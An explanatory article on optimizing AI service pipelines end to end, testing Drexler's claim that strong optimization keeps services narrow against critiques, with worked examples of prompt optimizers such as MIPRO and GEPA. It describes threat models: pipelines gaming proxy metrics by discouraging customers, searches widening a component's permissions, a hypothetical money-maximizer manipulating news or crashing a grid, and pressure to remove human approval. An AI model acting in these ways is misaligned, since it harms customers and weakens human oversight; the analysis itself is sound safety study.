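# Outer optimization of AI service pipelines: does tuning the whole for outcomes create an optimizer?

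## What it means to optimize a pipeline of AI services from outside

An AI service is a system that performs one limited task for a client, such as translating a page or finding the documents that match a query, and then stops. It works within fixed limits on computation and time, and its client may be a person or another program. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) described advanced AI as made up of such services, with larger ones calling on narrower ones.

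A pipeline is a chain or network of services in which the output of one becomes the input of the next. Its parts are called components, and the whole is called the composite. Most pipelines now include at least one language model, a program that produces text. The model's behaviour depends on its weights (the numbers set by training) and its prompt (the written instructions it receives). *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) surveys 26 methods for improving such composites automatically.

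Optimizing a pipeline from outside means treating it as one system with one score. A person or program runs the whole pipeline on a batch of tasks, scores the final results, changes something inside the pipeline, and keeps the change if the score rises. This cycle is the outer loop. The inner loop is what happens within each cycle, which may be training the components or only running them.

### A support desk as the example

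A company might answer its customers' written requests with a pipeline of four components. A router assigns each ticket a category, such as card delivery or refunds. A retriever fetches the relevant help pages and account records. A drafter, which is a language model, writes the reply. A checker compares the reply with the retrieved material, then sends the reply, returns it for rewriting, or passes the ticket to a human. The company scores the whole pipeline on one outcome metric, the share of tickets that close and that no customer reopens within seven days.

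Banks already run systems much like this. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes Nubank's support agents, which hand a conversation to a person when their confidence is low. Nubank tracks the self-service rate (the share of requests that need no human) and customer satisfaction, surveyed straight after the conversation. These measures can conflict, since a company can usually raise satisfaction by sending hard cases and frustrated customers to humans, which lowers the self-service rate.

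Closing a ticket also doesn't always solve the customer's problem. For this reason, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, measured repeat contact separately from the share of conversations that closed without a human operator. In their eight-day randomized test, a new agent raised the share closed without an operator from 63.3% to 80.8%, while repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. The seven-day clause in the invented example combines both measures in one number. That number is still a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the company wants, because it counts a customer who gives up in disgust as a success.

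Improving each component's score on its own job does not reliably improve the pipeline's results, which is a good reason to tune for the outcome directly. Stoianov and colleagues trained one version of their agent with an extra reward for matching the template answers of human operators. It matched them better than the version without that reward (0.494 against 0.389), but in live use it closed fewer conversations without help (78.6% against 84.4%). At Nubank, the versions that failed fewer offline tests also pleased customers more. That is probably partly because Nubank's tests checked things like whether the agent had looked up the delivery data, which is closer to the job than resemblance to a template.

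Suppose the support company does this and runs an outer loop for a month. The surviving version retrieves fewer passages, sends billing disputes to humans sooner, and ends each reply by asking customers to write again only if the problem persists. Nobody gave any of the four components the job of keeping tickets closed, but their arrangement serves that end. Has the company built an optimizer at the level of the whole pipeline?

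The outer loop is an optimizer because it searches for high scores, but whether the pipeline it produces is also an optimizer is an open question. A locksmith can file a key by trial and error until it opens the lock, but the key does not search for anything. The worrying case is a pipeline that is goal-directed, meaning that it adjusts its behaviour to bring about some result even in circumstances nobody planned for. Drexler expected strong tuning to keep services narrow, an argument that needs separate discussion.

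### What the outer loop can change

The survey by Lee and colleagues models a composite as a directed graph. Each node is an operation with its own parameters, which can be numerical (such as weights) or textual (such as prompts). Each edge has a condition that switches it on or off depending on the query and what has happened so far, so even a finished pipeline takes different paths for different inputs. The goal of optimization is the highest average score over a set of training queries. The score depends only on the final answer, so two support pipelines that send the same replies score the same even if their intermediate steps differ.

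For the support pipeline the adjustable settings look like this:

| Setting | An example of a change |
|---|---|
| Prompts | A new line in the drafter's instructions forbids promises about delivery dates |
| Worked examples | The drafter sees three past tickets with good replies before each new one |
| Model choice | A large model drafts, and a small cheap one routes |
| Thresholds and counts | The checker hands over to a human below 50% confidence instead of 70% |
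| Control flow | A rejected draft goes back to the drafter twice before a human sees it |
| Weights | The router trains again on last month's tickets |

These settings are hard to tune together because, as *Optimas* (2025) points out, they mix text with numbers and discrete choices with continuous ones, no gradient passes through the whole pipeline, and each score requires a complete run. Tuning the choice of models is still worth the effort on its own. *Compass* (2026) cites earlier work in which using a different model for each component beat using a single model for all of them.

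Several rows in the table belong to the harness, the code around a language model that sets its prompts, tools, memory and control flow. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold difference in performance on the same benchmark from changing the harness around a fixed model. An outer loop can therefore change performance substantially without changing the model's weights.

### The problem in symbols

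Where the components do have weights to train, the task splits into two levels. The formulation below adapts one that Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, wrote down for YouTube's recommender:

$$\theta^*(\varphi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L(\theta, \varphi)$$

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; M(\theta^*(\varphi), \varphi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(\varphi) \le C$$

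Here φ is a configuration, meaning every setting the outer loop controls, and θ is the weights. L is the training loss, M is the outcome metric, and G is the set of quantities, such as cost per ticket, that must stay under the limits C. The first line is the inner loop, which finds the weights that minimize L for a given configuration. The second is the outer loop, which picks the configuration whose trained system scores highest on M without breaking the limits.

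In the support pipeline, φ might specify twelve ticket categories instead of forty, five retrieved passages, and a particular wording for the drafter. With those settings, the inner loop trains the router on old tickets until its labels match the ones staff assigned. The outer loop then runs the whole pipeline and computes M, the number of tickets that stay closed, regardless of whether their labels were correct. L doesn't include reopened tickets, so the outcome affects the router only through φ, by determining which training setup is kept.

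Mathematicians call this nested structure a bilevel problem. Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, explain it with a leader and a follower. The leader is a manufacturer that sets a wholesale price, anticipating that the follower, a retailer, will order whatever quantity maximizes its own profit. The leader pursues its aim through the price it sets, without the follower ever adopting that aim.

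The follower may have several equally good responses. Many sets of weights may fit the old tickets equally well yet lead to different numbers of reopened tickets, so the formula does not determine the result. Theorists then assume either that the follower picks the response that is best for the leader (the optimistic convention) or that it picks the worst (the pessimistic convention). An outer loop that retrains the router from many random starts and keeps the run with the fewest reopened tickets comes close to making the optimistic assumption true. This selection can favour weights that lead to better outcomes even though no training step ever used the outcome.

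The symbols describe the goal, but *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the usual procedures may not solve the full two-level problem when inner training is complicated. It also explains that the outer level is judged on data the inner level has not seen to keep the outer level from choosing settings that merely overfit the training set.

Two variants matter later. In the first, the weights stay frozen, as when a company rents its language model. The first line of the formula drops out, leaving only the search for the harness with the highest expected reward. Researchers who work this way use "inner loop" and "outer loop" a little differently. In *Turbo Harness* (2026), the inner loop runs and scores a candidate, and the outer loop proposes the next. In the second variant, both levels optimize the same score. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues,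 2026) defines a single objective J(θ, h) over weights θ and harness h, and alternates between improving each. The weights now learn from the final result itself, which removes the separation in the router example.

### From tuning knobs to rewriting code

The oldest outer loops in machine learning tune hyperparameters, the settings that people fix before training begins. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018) gives the example of ridge regression, which fits a line to data while penalizing large coefficients. The strength of the penalty is the hyperparameter. The inner problem fits the coefficients for each strength, and the outer problem picks the strength with the lowest error on separate validation data.

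Neural architecture search extended this from a few numbers to the design of a whole network. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) noted that earlier methods could search only spaces of fixed length. They trained a controller, itself a neural network, to write descriptions of image-recognition networks piece by piece. They then trained each described network for 50 passes over the data and used its accuracy on 5,000 held-out images as the controller's reward. After 12,800 networks, the best design reached a 3.65% error rate on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark. According to the review *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), the work used 800 graphics processors for two weeks and set off the modern wave of such research. This family of methods is called AutoML, short for automated machine learning.

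AutoML tools work on language-model pipelines almost unchanged. *Building LLM Agent Systems the Deep Learning Way* (2026) applied Optuna, an ordinary hyperparameter tuner, to a question-answering pipeline. It ran 120 trials over settings such as the number of retrieved items and output length, searching on 30% of the dataset and testing on the rest.

In all these methods, a person writes down the possible options and the search chooses among them. Drexler noted in 2019 that automated search needed humans to define its search spaces, and expected new ones to depend on human insight for some time. Language models have since reduced that dependence, because they can write options that no person listed. Wang and colleagues present this as the main difference between their work and AutoML. Their agents read production code and write new network parts and reward rules. Meta-Harness applies the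 same approach to pipelines. Its outer loop gives a coding agent the source code, scores and execution records of every earlier candidate, and the agent writes the next ones. Lee and colleagues think the approach became practical only with the coding agents of early 2026.

A typical Meta-Harness run tries about 60 candidates, compared with Zoph and Le's 12,800, but its search isn't necessarily weaker because it uses more information. Zoph and Le's controller learned from a single accuracy figure per network, whereas Meta-Harness's coding agent can work out why an earlier candidate failed. In the most demanding setting, the agent reads a median of 82 files before each round of proposals.

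### Four forms, and people in the loop

Outer optimization of pipelines now takes four main forms. Prompt search changes only the text that the language models receive. DSPy, a Python library for building pipelines, does this partly by collecting worked examples from runs that scored well and adding them to the prompts. Search over code rewrites the harness, as Meta-Harness does. Joint training adjusts the components' weights using the final reward, sometimes together with the harness. WHALE is a recent example of joint training. Live selection tests competing versions on real users and keeps whichever does better.

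Live selection usually relies on an A/B test, which splits traffic at random between versions. In *A/B Agent* (2026), a language-model agent proposes strategies for recommendation systems, and each round gets 10% of production traffic, with a control group of the same size. In live selection, the score comes from people using the product, who may react to it, whereas the other three forms can work from stored tasks.

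Companies combine automatic and manual tuning. At Nubank, an automatic prompt optimizer tuned the instructions of the language models that judge conversations, while human experts revised the support agent's own prompts. Nubank used the judges' scores to discard weak versions. Ten variants of the card-delivery agent went live, each starting with 1% of traffic. Although much of this outer loop consisted of people reading numbers, they were still selecting the whole pipeline for its outcome. Automation makes the loop faster and easier to repeat, but a pipeline can be selected this way without it.

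### Searches that end and loops that continue

Many searches for a good configuration run once, before release. *Compass* observes that methods for tuning compound systems treat the resulting configuration as fixed once the system is in service. *Online Automated Algorithm Design with Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this offline approach with one in which design continues during the task, using the results so far.

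*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable test for the continuing kind of optimization. The system must use feedback from its own runs to make or select revisions, carry accepted revisions into later runs, and keep the means of making more. A program produced by a search and then exported passes only if it keeps an update mechanism when deployed. Adding entries to a log under fixed rules does not count as a revision.

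Suppose the support company launches a new product, and tickets arrive that no component has seen before. A pipeline from a one-off search may answer them badly, and its score then stays low until someone steps in. A continuing loop changes the pipeline until the score recovers, although nobody planned for the new product. The pipeline and loop together therefore meet the definition of goal-directedness given above, even if the pipeline at any one moment does not. Some of the disagreement about whether tuning "creates an optimizer" is about whether to count the loop as part of the system.

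Drexler's model relies on separating development from use, with a dedicated process that builds, tests and releases stable versions. Optimization loops that run continuously can keep some of that separation. *OpenLoopEvolve* (2026) borrows a practice from predictive modelling in which a challenger replaces the current champion only after a direct comparison, and operators can roll the change back. At YouTube, the agents that propose and rank changes run daily.

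*Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) removes the separation between the optimizer and the system it optimizes by having an agent edit its own harness in the middle of a task. Krentsel and colleagues object that outside searches need benchmarks, which many teams lack and which go stale, and that the resulting harness cannot change when the work exposes a flaw in it. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across apps, the agent had the same 96.9% pass rate on held-out tasks as an identical agent that could not edit itself, at 61% lower model cost. The agent can add to its history but not erase it, and a guardian program outside its control must approve each new version. By default, the guardian checks only that the new code builds.

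## Does strong optimization keep services narrow?

Drexler argued in his 2019 report that stronger optimization for a bounded task makes a system narrower and less surprising. People who worry about advanced AI often treat strong optimization as dangerous in itself, because they expect a system pushed harder towards a score to become more capable and its methods harder to foresee. Drexler pointed out that they usually have in mind open-ended objectives and weak limits on resources. If he is right about bounded tasks, a company that tunes its support pipeline hard for closed tickets will make it better only at closing tickets.

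### Race cars and buses

The argument runs as follows:

1. Optimizing a system for a task constrains its structure and behaviour, and so limits what else it can do.
2. Off-task abilities cost something, such as memory, training time or computation.
3. If the objective charges for those costs, optimization strips the off-task abilities out, along with any off-task modelling and planning.
4. Practical services have bounded tasks and limited budgets, so harder optimization makes them narrower.

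Drexler wrote that a competitive race car cannot carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record. The race car needs no rule against carrying passengers, because extra seats would slow it down. In the same way, he wrote, an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path. He applied the point to scheming as well, writing that well-optimized components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Searching for elaborate plans with strange side effects takes computation, and optimization that penalizes computation reduces that search.

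Step 3 removes less than the examples suggest. Drexler allowed that a service might perform tasks nobody knows about, and claimed only that those tasks would not both use substantial resources and be irrelevant to the external objective. An unwanted ability that raises the score is relevant in this sense, so optimization keeps it. In the support pipeline, an ability to discourage customers from writing back would be one example. Optimization narrows a system to whatever the metric rewards, so the system fits the intended job only as well as the metric does.

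### The conditions

Drexler expected optimization to reduce risk when the objective is bounded in space, time and scope, and penalizes both resource consumption and off-task effects. If an objective has bounds but no penalties, distant and long-term effects don't affect the score, so optimization neither favors nor discourages them. Stronger optimization actively reduces unwanted effects only when the objective penalizes them.

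In the notation used earlier, an outer loop that met all the conditions would maximize something like

$$M(\varphi) - \lambda R(\varphi) - \mu E(\varphi)$$

where M is a bounded outcome metric, R is the resources the pipeline uses, E is its off-task effects on people, and λ and μ are positive prices. The two-level formula given earlier had limits in place of prices, and the difference matters. Suppose the company allows five cents per ticket and the pipeline needs three. The other two cents carry no penalty, so off-task abilities can survive in the slack. A limit squeezes them out only when the pipeline is pressing against it. Drexler's version needs a price, which designers may set above the market cost of computation in order to shape the system.

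An objective can be unbounded even when its subject is narrow. Drexler recalled the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a machine whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess could pursue that goal by converting every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. By contrast, a translator given one sentence to translate is finished once it has translated that sentence, however intelligent it is.

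Drexler argued that the outer loop is bounded too. Finding the best system for a given task, with given machines and in an acceptably short time, requires no open-ended activity in the world, and neither does designing the systems that do the designing. This describes a search like Meta-Harness, which stops after a limited number of candidates, much better than it describes live selection, which experiments on customers and may never be given an end date by the company.

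### Where end-to-end training fits

Drexler conceded that end-to-end training, which adjusts every part of a system at once based on the final result, tends to produce black boxes, whose inner workings do not correspond to separate tasks that people could test individually. He denied that it leads to a single black box that does everything. A system that drives cars, holds witty conversations and does AI research has many different ends, and it is hard to say what one reward would train all those abilities well.

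He added that some skills are best learned outside the task that needs them. Children often chase balls on playgrounds but rarely into roads, so a driving system trained only on roads may respond badly when a child runs into one. It would do better with a separate model of human behavior trained on many settings. Drexler therefore treated reinforcement learning (training by reward) as a way to make focused services, including services that manage other services.

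Drexler's case against a single do-everything system doesn't rule out this kind of tuning. A support desk has one end-to-end task, from a customer's message to a closed ticket, and the company could train all four of the desk's components together on that result. The boundaries between services would then stay clear, while the inside of each service became opaque.

### Do business metrics meet the conditions?

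Whether the argument applies to a real pipeline depends on the pipeline's outcome metric. The table compares three common metrics with Drexler's model case, translation. Retention is the share of customers who still use a product after a set period.

| Outcome metric | Bounded in time | Bounded in scope | Charges for resources | Charges for off-task effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of one translated sentence | Yes | Yes | Easy to add | Few to charge for |
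| Tickets closed and not reopened within seven days | Yes | Partly | Only if the company adds cost per ticket | No |
| Retention after 90 days | Only the measurement | No | No | No |
| Revenue | Only the accounting period | No | No | No |

Of the three metrics, closed tickets come closest to keeping a service narrow. Each ticket is a small job with a deadline, and companies usually watch the cost. But the metric limits the means only partly, since a customer who gives up still counts as a success. Retention is measured over a set period but puts almost no limit on means, since habits, moods and the difficulty of cancelling all affect whether people stay. Revenue is worse because a company can always earn more, and money buys the resources to earn it with, so optimization no longer trims the acquisition of resources as waste. Switching to profit counts the costs the company pays but not those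 it imposes on others.

Drexler himself gave examples of this kind. One was XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to keep conversations going as long as possible. Another was a hypothetical reinforcement-learning system with internet access and the objective of maximizing the net flow of money into certain accounts. It could take a short position, which pays off when a price falls, and then make the price fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. He thought people might well build highly adaptive money-maximizers and that these would present "particularly difficult problems".

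Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) discusses social media algorithms that maximize engagement. He argues that they cause addiction and polarization by doing what people selected them to do, not by pursuing goals of their own. This example counts against reading his 2019 argument as a general reassurance about tuning for outcomes, because commercial metrics often don't meet the conditions he set there.

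He also saw a risk, whatever the metric, that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour nobody intended, and he found no clear line between agents and non-agents that would make such cases easy to spot. Part of his 2019 remedy was that developers would notice which arrangements of components misbehave and avoid them. Human designers may well do that, but an automated search will avoid those arrangements only if the misbehaviour lowers the score.

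### Will structured services stay competitive?

Most early critics accepted the reasoning behind bounded tasks but questioned whether anyone would keep to them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected integrated systems to outperform structured ones, because end-to-end training had already done so in computer vision and language processing. He later argued more precisely that, for any task, the structured system does better until data, model size and computation pass some threshold, after which a single integrated system does better on cases like those it trained on. Harder tasks have a higher threshold, so at any moment structured systems handle the hardest work, and integrated ones gradually replace them as resources grow.

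Shah granted that structured systems cope better with unfamiliar cases, but he thought integration would make it harder to limit what a system can do by controlling what information each component receives. Drexler had argued that such limits work because a component cannot pass on information it does not have. Once services share internal representations, it becomes hard to know what any of them lacks.

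Drexler replied that integration needs some mechanism even inside a black box, and that the same mechanisms can link separate services. For example, developers could jointly fine-tune services that often work together. The two positions are closer than they look when a pipeline has one outcome, because Shah's objection then challenges transparency more than narrowness. A support desk trained as a single unit would be harder to inspect, as Shah feared, but it would still handle only support tickets.

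Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised related doubts in *Comments on CAIS* (CAIS is short for Drexler's "comprehensive AI services"). He agreed that services would probably replace people in many difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. But he expected learned interfaces to outcompete ones that humans can understand, because people are not clever enough to work out the best internal structures. Drexler's model also requires each service to have a known task. If a "service" can be any useful piece of computation, Ngo wrote, then each lobe of the human brain is a service, and together they make up the sort of agent that worries people.

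The component that combines the services is harder to keep narrow. To assemble services for new tasks, it needs broad knowledge of the world, and to carry out and monitor complex plans, it probably needs very long episodes, meaning stretches of activity judged as one unit. Training may not make this overseer short-sighted the way it does a translator. If the overseer has goals, it can use every other service to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would split the overseer into bounded services too, which turns the dispute back into one about performance. In a support pipeline, the control flow does a little of this combining when it decides whether to retrieve again, redraft or call a human. It makes only a few choices, over minutes, so the worry applies weakly there and more strongly to an agent that runs a whole customer relationship.

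Ngo also expected companies to take humans out of the loop for efficiency. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep them. The separate systems then merge into one that makes decisions and acts, perhaps with an instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threat models. This scenario applies the revenue row of the table to a whole firm.

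### The pull towards agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an economic reason for expecting this. A tool AI only supplies information for a human to act on, while an agent AI acts itself. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process speeds up when only some of its steps get faster. If human approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. The better the AI, the more a company gains by removing the human. Customers also prefer agents. Most people who ask for directions, for example, would rather be driven there.

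Human checks can also become worthless. In advanced chess, where people play with computer help, players at first chose most of the moves themselves and later picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents think better than tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing, so given enough data to learn when that is best, it should at least match a tool. It can also choose which data to learn from and how long to compute. Much of the evidence for this concerns small choices inside training or computation, such as which parts of an input a network attends to. A program that picks learning rates is an agent in this loose sense, and Drexler would readily call it a service. The evidence supports letting systems make such choices, but it does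 not show that a system must pursue goals over long periods to perform well. The economic argument is a bigger problem for Drexler because, if it is right, companies will loosen the limits on authority and the requirements for human approval that keep a service bounded.

Drexler's answer was to separate the steps of large projects. In the design he describes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, AI systems compete to propose plans, humans choose among them with AI advice, specialized systems carry out pieces within set budgets, and other systems check the results. Space programmes already work like this, and no single person or agent controls the whole. On this view, an intelligent overseer is a set of roles. The design is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether a company that keeps these steps separate will outcompete one that doesn't, which was the point Ngo and Gwern pressed.

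Four years after his report, Drexler still held that optimization acts as a constraint, but he qualified the claim. Language models did face pressure to become smaller and cheaper. But as they became more capable, demand grew, so more copies ran, used more resources in total and affected the world more. He also wrote that Darwinian pressures bring out agentic tendencies over evolutionary time, and that AI evolution can be fast. He now thought that general agents were easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them.

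### Narrow in role, broad in ability

The biggest change since 2019 affects step 2 of the argument, the claim that off-task abilities use up resources. According to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, many readers took the report to mean that developers would train a model from scratch for each task, using only as much computation as the task needed. Drexler may not have intended this. Developers now train one large general model, called a foundation model, and adapt it to particular jobs with little extra computation.

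The essay illustrates the difference with invented prices. Suppose that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Ten tasks then cost $10 trillion, and a company has every reason to leave out abilities it does not need. Now suppose that a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation another $1 billion. Ten tasks then cost $1.009 trillion, and the base model already includes the unneeded abilities. A company that needs a narrow service would use this more capable model and instruct it to do only the narrow job.

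Some pressure to specialize remains, because larger and more general models cost more to run. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* predicts that companies will compress models as far as a task allows, so they will compress a translation model further than one that does a chief executive's work. An outer loop that penalizes cost per ticket will switch the router to a smaller model, as Drexler predicted, but that model will usually still be able to write a poem or a persuasive letter.

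A component can be narrow in ability, meaning it can do only one job, or narrow in role, meaning it could do others but its instructions, information, tools and permissions confine it to one. In 2019 Drexler wrote that competencies far from a system's task would be "reliably absent", which describes systems that are narrow in ability. That is no longer true of a language model prompted to route tickets. In his 2025 essay, he wrote that systems that act should have scopes bounded in authority and resources, and he explicitly excluded capability from the list. The change is smaller than it sounds, since he had already argued in 2019 that broad knowledge of the world is compatible with a bounded task.

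However, giving a component a narrow role limits it less securely than leaving it without the ability to do other things. Language models learn from text by and about people who seek power, money and survival, and Drexler accepts that they can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts it. He regards this as a contingent risk that training and design can reduce, not as a built-in drive. Components may also share faults. If the drafter and the checker both run on versions of one base model, a blind spot in that model can affect both, so the checker can miss the drafter's mistakes.

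An outer loop can also change components' roles, because the harness defines them. Suppose the support company lets its search decide which tools each component may use. Letting the drafter issue refunds would close many tickets at once. The model can already use such a tool, so the search has to add only a few lines of code. The search will probably reject the change if the score includes the cost of refunds, but it will keep the change if the score counts only closed tickets. In 2019, widening a service usually meant paying to train a new ability, which cost-sensitive optimization discouraged. With general models, the same optimization will widen a component's role whenever the gain in score outweighs the cost.

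## How prompt and pipeline optimizers work

Prompt search is the mildest form of outer optimization. In the support pipeline, the router, the drafter and the checker each have a prompt, and a prompt optimizer rewrites those three prompts so that more tickets stay closed. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) points out that the score for the final result does not show whether the router did its own job well. The optimizer also can't try every prompt, because a prompt can be any string of text. Designers tend to have few scored examples and can run only a limited number of tests.

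### Choosing from a menu

DSPy's early optimizers search over worked examples taken from the pipeline's successful runs. Whenever the final score passes a threshold, they save what each component received and produced. If a ticket stays closed, the router's label and the drafter's reply are both saved as examples, even if the label was wrong and the drafter wrote a good reply anyway. A random search then tries different sets of these examples in the prompts and keeps the set that scores best.

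MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues added to DSPy, searches over instructions as well as examples. A language model reads a summary of the data and of the pipeline's code, then writes several candidate instructions for each component. At its heaviest setting, the later version MIPROv2 prepares 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples per component. A pipeline with three components therefore has (18 × 18)³ possible combinations, or about 34 million.

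MIPRO chooses which combination to test next using a tree-structured Parzen estimator, a statistical model often used to tune settings when each trial takes a lot of time or computation. The estimator splits past trials into better and worse ones, then favours the options, and pairings of options, that appear more often among the better ones. MIPRO runs the chosen combination on a small random batch of tasks, records the score and repeats, periodically checking the highest-scoring combinations on the full training set. For example, if a brief drafter works well only alongside a strict checker, the estimator might favour that pairing after enough trials.

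MIPRO beat simpler optimizers on five of seven pipelines that used the small model Llama 3 8B, by up to 13% in accuracy. But its set of candidates stays fixed once the search begins, so if all 18 drafter instructions omit a rule about refunds, running more trials won't add one.

### GEPA: learning from the record of a failure

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) keeps writing new instructions throughout the search. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced it in *GEPA* (2025), which later appeared at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. Each rollout, or complete run of the pipeline on one task, leaves a readable trace of what each component received, reasoned and produced. The scoring program often produces text too, such as compiler error messages. An optimizer that uses only a numerical score discards nearly all of this information. GEPA passes the traces and scoring text to a language model, which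 diagnoses the fault and rewrites a prompt.

The designers first split their tasks into a training set, whose traces the language model may read, and a validation set, which serves only to compare candidates. In outline, the search runs like this:

```
candidates = [original pipeline]
score the original on every validation task

while rollouts remain in the budget:
    parent    = draw one candidate from the Pareto frontier
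    component = next component in a fixed rotation
    batch     = 3 random training tasks

    run parent on batch; record traces, scores, written feedback
    new_prompt = language model rewrites the component's prompt
                 in the light of that record
    child = copy of parent, with new_prompt in that component

    if child scores higher than parent on batch:
        add child to candidates
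        score child on every validation task

    (optional, at most 5 times per search)
        merge two suitable candidates and test the result

return the candidate with the best average validation score
```

The rewriting model has standing instructions to write down any niche facts about the task that appear in the record, since the component may not have them next time, and any general strategy that worked. The test on three tasks filters out poor rewrites with few runs. Most of the budget goes to validation, where each surviving candidate runs on up to 300 tasks.

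GEPA uses a Pareto frontier to choose which candidate to rewrite next. It keeps every candidate that has the best score on at least one validation task, then drops any that another candidate matches or beats on every task and beats on at least one. It picks one of the rest at random, favoring those with the best score on more tasks. Agrawal and colleagues found that a search that always rewrites the candidate with the best average tends to get stuck refining one idea. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this approach gained about 6 points over the original prompts, against 12 for the frontier method.

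Two candidates can be merged when they descend from the same ancestor, both improve on it, and their changes are in different components. The merged candidate takes each changed prompt from the lineage that changed it.

### One round on the support pipeline

Suppose the support company runs GEPA on stored tickets. It can't send new replies to last year's customers and wait a week to see who writes back, so it counts a reply as a success if it contains the solution that finally settled the ticket. (This is a second proxy, standing in for the first.)

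The router's prompt is next in turn to be revised. GEPA draws the original pipeline from its candidates and runs it on three training tickets, and the pipeline solves one. In one of the failures, a customer who has just moved house asks where her new card is. The router labels the ticket "card delivery", the retriever fetches the page on delivery times, and the drafter advises waiting another five days. The checker approves the reply because it agrees with the page. According to the written feedback, the card had gone to the old address, and staff had to correct the address and issue another card.

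The rewriting model compares this with the ticket that succeeded, where the router chose the label "account details" and the retriever pulled up the customer's address history. It adds a rule to the router's prompt to choose "account details" when a customer mentions a recent move, even if the question is about a card. With the new rule the pipeline solves two of the three tickets, so GEPA adds the new version to the pool and runs it on the validation set, which has only five tickets in this example. Version A in the table comes from an earlier round, and version B is the new one.

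| Version | Prompt that changed | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Ticket 4 | Ticket 5 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | No | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| A | Drafter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 |
| B | Router | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |

B solves every ticket the original solves, plus one more, so the original drops off the frontier. A now holds three records and B holds two, which gives A a 60% chance of being the next parent and B a 40% chance. A search that selected on average score alone would have dropped B, and with it the only solution to ticket 4. Because A and B changed different components of the same ancestor, GEPA can also combine A's drafter with B's router. The combination might solve all five tickets, or fewer than A does alone, so it has to be tested like any other candidate.

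### The reported gains

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks with Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. They also ran GRPO on Qwen, with 24,000 rollouts per task. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that generates several answers to the same task and adjusts the model's weights to favor answers that scored above the group's average. The table gives the Qwen scores, out of 100, on test tasks the optimizers had not used.

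| Task | What it requires | Original prompts | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answering questions from several articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | Obeying exact rules about the answer's form | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | Finding every article that bears on a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | Using an outside model without leaking private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
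| AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | Mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO by 6 points on average and by 19 on HotpotQA, though GRPO won on AIME. The paper's best-known figure, up to 35 times fewer rollouts, comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Over the full searches, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO. GRPO trained only a small set of added weights in these comparisons, which might have limited its performance, but the gap was similar in a separate HoVer run where GRPO trained all of the weights.

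GEPA's average lead over MIPROv2 was 7.0 points with Qwen and 6.6 with GPT-4.1 Mini. The abstract also reports a lead of more than 10 points, which holds for single tasks, such as AIME with Qwen. Merging raised scores by about 1 point with GPT-4.1 Mini and lowered them by about 2.5 with Qwen, perhaps because the lineages were merged before they had accumulated different enough lessons.

### Independent comparisons in 2026

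Much of GEPA's gain seems to come from proposing many prompts and keeping the best one, rather than from reading traces. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) compared GEPA with a plainer method, in which a language model writes a prompt from a few random training examples, and the prompt is kept if it beats the best so far on validation tasks. On the same six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, both methods averaged 61.1, compared with 50.2 for the original prompts. The plain method needed 1,761 rollouts on average, less than half of GEPA's budget. GEPA scored 6 points higher on HotpotQA and nearly 5 higher on LiveBench-Math, but 4 lower on PUPA and 5 lower on HoVer. These are single runs, and the plain method did well on HoVer only after Chen raised its budget to GEPA's level. Reading traces probably matters most when a task has several steps that can each go wrong.

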